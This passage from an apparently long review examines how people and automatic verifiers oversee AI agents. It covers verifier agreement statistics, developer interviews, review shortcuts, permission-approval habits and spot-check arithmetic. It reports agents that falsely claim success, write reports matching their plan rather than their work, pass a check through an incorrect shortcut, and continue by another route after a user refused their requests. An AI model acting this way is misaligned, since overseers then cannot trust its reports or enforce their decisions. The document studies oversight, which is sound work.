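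One annotator explained several of these. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. It applied all the right filters, and the annotator trusted the result until the verifier pointed out a cheaper car in the same list. In another, the agent listed the services at a parcel drop-off point, and the annotator accepted them because they sounded normal for the company, although no screenshot showed any of them. The annotator concluded that "a workflow can look methodical and still fail on the final selection step". Participants in the Magentic-UI studies accepted wrong answers for the same reason, but nothing alerted them to the errors.

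After seeing the verifier's reasoning, the annotators gave the same outcome verdict more often than before (82.5% instead of 79.6%), but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Kappa fell because the annotators' changes made failure verdicts more common, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 53% to about 63%. The annotators did not agree with each other more often on process.

These results can't show how many of the 34 changes were corrections, because there was no independent record of the truth. Some annotators may have deferred to the verifier. The same problem affects the paper's main claim, that the Universal Verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. For outcomes on these web runs, the claim relies on a kappa of 0.58 between the verifier and the labels that annotators gave after seeing its verdict. With the labels they gave beforehand, kappa was 0.39,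 well below the 0.57 between two people. The verifier reached 0.64 on a separate set of 140 runs, but its developers had used that set to refine it.

A verifier can also reduce the number of runs a person has to check. On the 74 AndroidWorld runs, a reviewer could accept VeriCUA's verdicts and examine only the 13 runs on which it gave none. If the reviewer judged those correctly, 3 of the 41 failed runs would be accepted as successful. By comparison, participants who checked web answers themselves missed nearly half of the wrong ones, though their tasks were very different from the AndroidWorld ones. VeriCUA also had complete access to the phone, which few reviewers could give it. Still, it would save reviewers a lot of time, since each check takes about 97 seconds of computer time and no human attention.

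Cui and colleagues argue that checking a task is often easier than doing it, which is a general reason to expect such savings. To buy a book, an agent has to search, order and pay, while a verifier only has to open the order page. They point out that the same model completed 55.9% of the OSWorld tasks but judged 83.1% of the runs correctly. That comparison exaggerates how much easier checking is, because a verifier that passed every run would be right 55.9% of the time.

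One argument against relying on automatic verifiers is that the reviewer then has to judge the verifier, which can fail in the same ways as a person. *OSReward* tested 27 models as judges and found that they tended to accept false claims of success and relied more on the agent's narrative than on the screen. On OSReward-Hard, the best model was right less than 70% of the time and the average was 52%. That set consists mostly of runs on which human graders had disagreed, so the models were least reliable on the runs where a reviewer would most want a second opinion.

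*CUAAudit* (2026) compared several models as auditors of desktop runs and found that they disagreed substantially, partly because the final screen alone was ambiguous. The models with the most accurate verdicts did not always have the best-calibrated confidence, so a verifier's confidence isn't a dependable guide to whether its verdict is correct. The measured success rate can also depend heavily on the choice of verifier. On one set of Fara-7B's web runs, the benchmark's own verifier counted 74.6% as successes and the Universal Verifier counted 37.9%.

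People can judge a verifier once and then use it on many runs. *ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a verifier to select 1,777 desktop runs as training data. People graded 100 of the accepted runs without seeing the verifier's verdict, and they agreed that 87 were successes (95% interval 79.0% to 92.2%). Most of the other 13 were borderline. In a larger audit, *CUA-Universe* (2026) found that 475 of 480 accepted runs were complete successes and the other five were partial successes, while 25 of 480 rejected runs had succeeded. Such an audit applies only to similar tasks and agents, and its results reflect any mistakes the graders make.

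A reviewer also can't learn from an audit whether a particular run is one of the exceptions, and needs the verifier's evidence to judge that. The reviewer has to take a bare verdict of "failed" on trust, but can check a statement such as "the media store lists three new clips" in less time than it takes to read the trace. Such evidence narrows the gulf of evaluation, because the verifier has found the decisive fact and the reviewer only has to confirm it.

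Verdicts of success are harder to confirm in this way. One contradicting fact is enough to show that a run failed, but confirming a success means checking that the run met every requirement in the verifier's list and that the list is complete. The agent that leaked an API key while pushing a repository to GitLab would have met every requirement in a list based only on the instruction. For this reason, the Universal Verifier searches separately for unrequested side effects. A reviewer who set the task can also read the list, which is much shorter than the trace, and look for missing requirements.

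## How people review agents in practice

In the experiments, researchers told people to check the agent's work and gave them time to do it. On the job, people decide for themselves how much to check, usually while they have other things to do. Interviews, fieldwork and usage records give some idea of what they choose, although most of this evidence comes from software developers.

### Before, during and after a run

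Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Nearly all of them used agents several times a week, and 12 worked for the same company as the researchers. They described four kinds of oversight:

- setting limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete;
- planning with the agent and dividing the job into pieces small enough to test separately;
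- watching the agent work;
- reviewing the result.

The developers talked most about reviewing the result, and they rarely watched the agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers gave the agent small tasks that it finished quickly. Some noticed trouble indirectly, for example when a run was taking unusually long. One found that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, and instead stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again.

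Usage records also suggest that people mostly respond after the agent has acted. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to what it had done in 45.7%, for instance by correcting it or reporting a failure.

The amount of review depended on the job. One developer in the interviews approved every line, because colleagues might need to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Several found the agent's code slow to review because they had not written it. Each correction also meant reviewing the code again, since the agent might have changed something else.

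### Four shortcuts

To save time, the developers used four shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. One was to treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did. Developers who did this looked only at the plan and the result. This is risky because, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, an agent that has departed from its plan may still write a final report that matches the plan more closely than the work it did.

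Developers also relied on passing tests, and one explained that test results are easier to review than code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, however, participants missed most of the defects in code that passed its checks. Some of the interviewed developers recognised that this shortcut depends on the quality of the tests. One argued that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. The reviewer would still have to think of the case that matters, such as the refund in the billing task.

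The third shortcut was to skim. One developer looked through the list of functions and asked the agent whether any that looked odd were needed. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through the program, to check whether the main parts were there. Skimming can reveal an unnecessary function or a missing component, but probably not a defect like the single wrong comparison in the timetable task.

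Finally, developers tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. This developer read every line and found that the code "looked legit", but was in a poor position to understand a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners also resolved fewer silent defects than advanced programmers.

Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the agents tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4%, so an answer they agree on is right about 94% of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68). If they always make the same errors, they always agree, and the answer is still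 right 80% of the time.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can review. The interviews can't show how often each shortcut lets an error through, because developers can only describe errors that somebody eventually found.

### When people stop reading

*Let the Agent Do It?* is a more recent study of how software practitioners decide what to let an agent do. The researchers interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions and oversight. Respondents could often choose more than one answer.

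| What practitioners said they do | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve them by default | 20.6% |
| Take less care over them than they used to | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Sometimes skip or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning | 42.1% |

People gave up on reading the agents' reasoning because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much text. One participant said that following it closely would turn a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Sometimes people could not read it. In one case the reasoning disappeared when the final answer arrived, and another participant could not tell what an agent's helpers were doing when several worked at once.

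Deadlines also reduced review. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything," and shipped the code after a test worked. Most survey respondents (70.1%) said they paid more attention to important or risky work, but a deadline can lead people to skip review even when the stakes are high.

These figures are self-reports, and people may be less careful than they think. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission requests. This high rate doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one request in 100 were unsafe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. To measure care, researchers would need to know which requests users should have refused.

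In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, although 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests during a debugging session. The agent stopped asking but continued the work another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

More than half of respondents (57.9%) wanted a lasting log of what the agent had done, even though many skip what they already have. People can consult a log when they have a particular question, whereas they have to read the reasoning as it appears. The researchers recommend making it easier to find important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent used, instead of simply showing more.

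### Who notices a false report

People who skip the reasoning depend more on the agent's report of what it did. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions, some from an earlier release of the SWE-chat data. A language model found episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded episodes that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

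In 22.6% of the episodes in which developers objected, the agent had misreported its work, usually by claiming success too early. Because this figure covers only those episodes, it doesn't measure how often agents' reports are false overall. In one case, a developer asked the agent to confirm that a feature was complete and working, and the agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

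The study identified episodes by developers' objections, so it covers only problems that a developer noticed. It would include the missing column, which caused an error message, but not a false claim that nobody questioned. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the records also omit errors that developers fixed themselves without mentioning them.

The same selection affects the figures on who fixed the problem, because the study was designed to leave out errors that an agent fixed before anyone complained. Of the 1,504 episodes where the conversation showed a resolution, 91.5% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer objected, 5.5% with the developer taking over, and 3.0% with the agent correcting itself. Agents corrected themselves more often, in about a fifth of resolved episodes, when the problem was a malformed command or a similar slip, which often produces an immediate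 error message.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message, but misreporting made up a rising share of the episodes. Part of that rise may reflect a shift towards command-line agents, for which misreporting made up 26.7% of episodes, compared with 20.4% for agents inside code editors. The rise was not statistically significant within either group.

A developer's acceptance of an agent's work is weak evidence that the work was good. Baumann and colleagues found that agents wrote virtually all the committed code in 41% of sessions. In those sessions, 65% of the code that agents produced ended up in the project, compared with 56% when people and agents both contributed. The higher figure could mean better code or less scrutiny. A security scanner found about 3.2 times as many new vulnerabilities per line of code when the agent wrote virtually all of it,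 which suggests that better code alone doesn't explain the higher acceptance rate.

### A right answer from the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a case in which an agent got the right result but did the work incorrectly. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. They examined three practices: auditing finished runs, monitoring runs in progress and steering the agent before a run.

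In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's rule is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly for the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's averages, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the run passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's procedure.

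Suppose the light makes five flies speed up by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 millimetres per second. The average is 5. An agent that used only the middle fly would also report 5, but if it had used only the first fly, it would have reported 1. A laboratory that reused this single-fly method on new data could not rely on the result matching the average again.

Reading the agent's steps exposed the faulty method, as it had exposed a missing check in one of the Magentic-UI tasks. But the record that someone has to read can be long. Passi and Singh cite a system whose five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

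Experts can save time by knowing what to look for. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. The two lines should alternate, so if they don't, the data are wrong. But this check can miss errors. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot would still look plausible.

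The team also debated how much of the method to put in the prompt. A detailed prompt gives a reviewer a definite standard for judging the agent's work, but an expert has to write it. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt and cost more to run with a detailed one.

### Stepping in on the web

Studies of agents that operate websites are closer to computer use, but their participants were volunteers in arranged sessions. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues paid 20 people to do 20 tasks each with an agent in their browser. Half the tasks were standard and participants chose the rest. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the person could let it continue, pause it or take over. The 400 runs form a dataset called CowCorpus.

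| Pattern | When people stepped in | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | The agent finished the task |
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | The person tended to keep control |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | The person and the agent took turns |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | The person consistently handed control back |

The researchers set their sorting method to produce four groups, so there may not be exactly four natural styles. Twenty people are also too few to estimate how common each style is among users. In the data used to train a prediction model, people in the takeover group stepped in at 11 of 131 steps, and people in the hands-on group stepped in at 37 of 296.

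Guo and colleagues report that people took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a standard task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task they had chosen. Those averages imply about 500 human actions in total, but the paper also reports 1,476 human actions out of more than 4,200, so the overall share of actions taken by people is uncertain.

Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, help with difficult pages and express preferences. Some realised they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one. Someone who reviewed that run afterwards would realise this too late to influence the choice. An intervention shows that a person noticed something, but the lack of one could mean either that the work was fine or that nobody was paying attention.

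Guo and colleagues then built an agent that asked for help only when a model predicted that the person would want to step in. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than participants had rated the original. However, the general model the researchers adapted for this agent had identified only 22% of the steps where people had intervened. Users may like an agent that interrupts them less even if it misses many of the moments when they would step in.

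In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Apple, asked what people want to see. They first reviewed nine agents and discussed the designs with eight practitioners. Then 20 employees of a large technology company gave instructions to what they thought was an agent, while a researcher in another room moved the mouse. Some tasks went well, but in others the "agent" got stuck, chose the wrong option or was about to spend money.

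Participants wanted the agent's actions to be visible on screen, but they did not expect to watch all of them in everyday use. They wanted details when the agent had to make a choice, and one participant did not want to be told about a click on the only button available. They also wanted the agent to ask permission just before doing anything irreversible. For routine work, some preferred a short summary at the end.

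Participants valued watching the agent partly because they could see how far it had searched. One pointed out that anyone who saw it scroll through a list of holiday homes would know that it had looked at only six. Reviewers in the web experiments had trouble spotting this kind of omission when they checked a finished answer.

Participants also recognised that a stop button is little use when nobody is watching. They wanted the agent to notify them of errors, but it can't report a silent error, such as wrongly treating a setting as saved because its switch moved.

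The two interview studies differ on unfamiliar work. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they would want the agent to explain more and pause more often on a website they did not know. The developers in Dhanorkar's study said they trusted the agent when they lacked the knowledge to check it. Both accounts may be accurate, since Cheng's participants were stating a preference and Dhanorkar's developers were describing what they had done. People may want to check unfamiliar work most closely but lack the knowledge to do so.

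### When a spot check is enough

Skimming or checking a sample can still be a sensible choice. A check is worth making if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose an agent is wrong 10% of the time, and a four-minute check catches half of its errors, roughly as in the controlled Magentic-UI study. If a poor restaurant recommendation wastes 20 minutes, the check saves one minute on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 20) and isn't worth making. If a wrong payment takes five hours to sort out, the check saves 15 minutes on average.

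Lighter checks are often enough for developers because they can restore an earlier version of their code. In 90.5% of Tang and colleagues' episodes, the only harm was lost effort or trust. Someone whose agent has sent an email or submitted an expense claim may be unable to undo it.

The choice of what to check also matters. If a share p of the entries in a large batch is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in a random sample of n entries is approximately:

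1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the earlier example, an agent's script copies 300 invoices and mishandles refunds. If 15 of the invoices are refunds, a random check of ten entries has about a 40% chance of including one. To reach 95%, the reviewer would have to check just over 50 entries. A reviewer who thinks of refunds needs to look up only one refund. Like the biologist's plot of the fly's legs, this check is quick because the person knows where an error is likely to be.

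To decide how much to check, people also need to know how often the agent is wrong, but they will underestimate this if they rely on their own reviews. If an agent made a mistake in 20% of jobs and the reviewer caught 39% of the mistakes, as in *Looks Fine to Me*, the reviewer would see mistakes in only about 8% of jobs. Almost a third of the respondents in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. If they then catch fewer mistakes, the agent will seem even more reliable. They would get a better estimate by thoroughly checking a few randomly chosen jobs, including ones that look fine.
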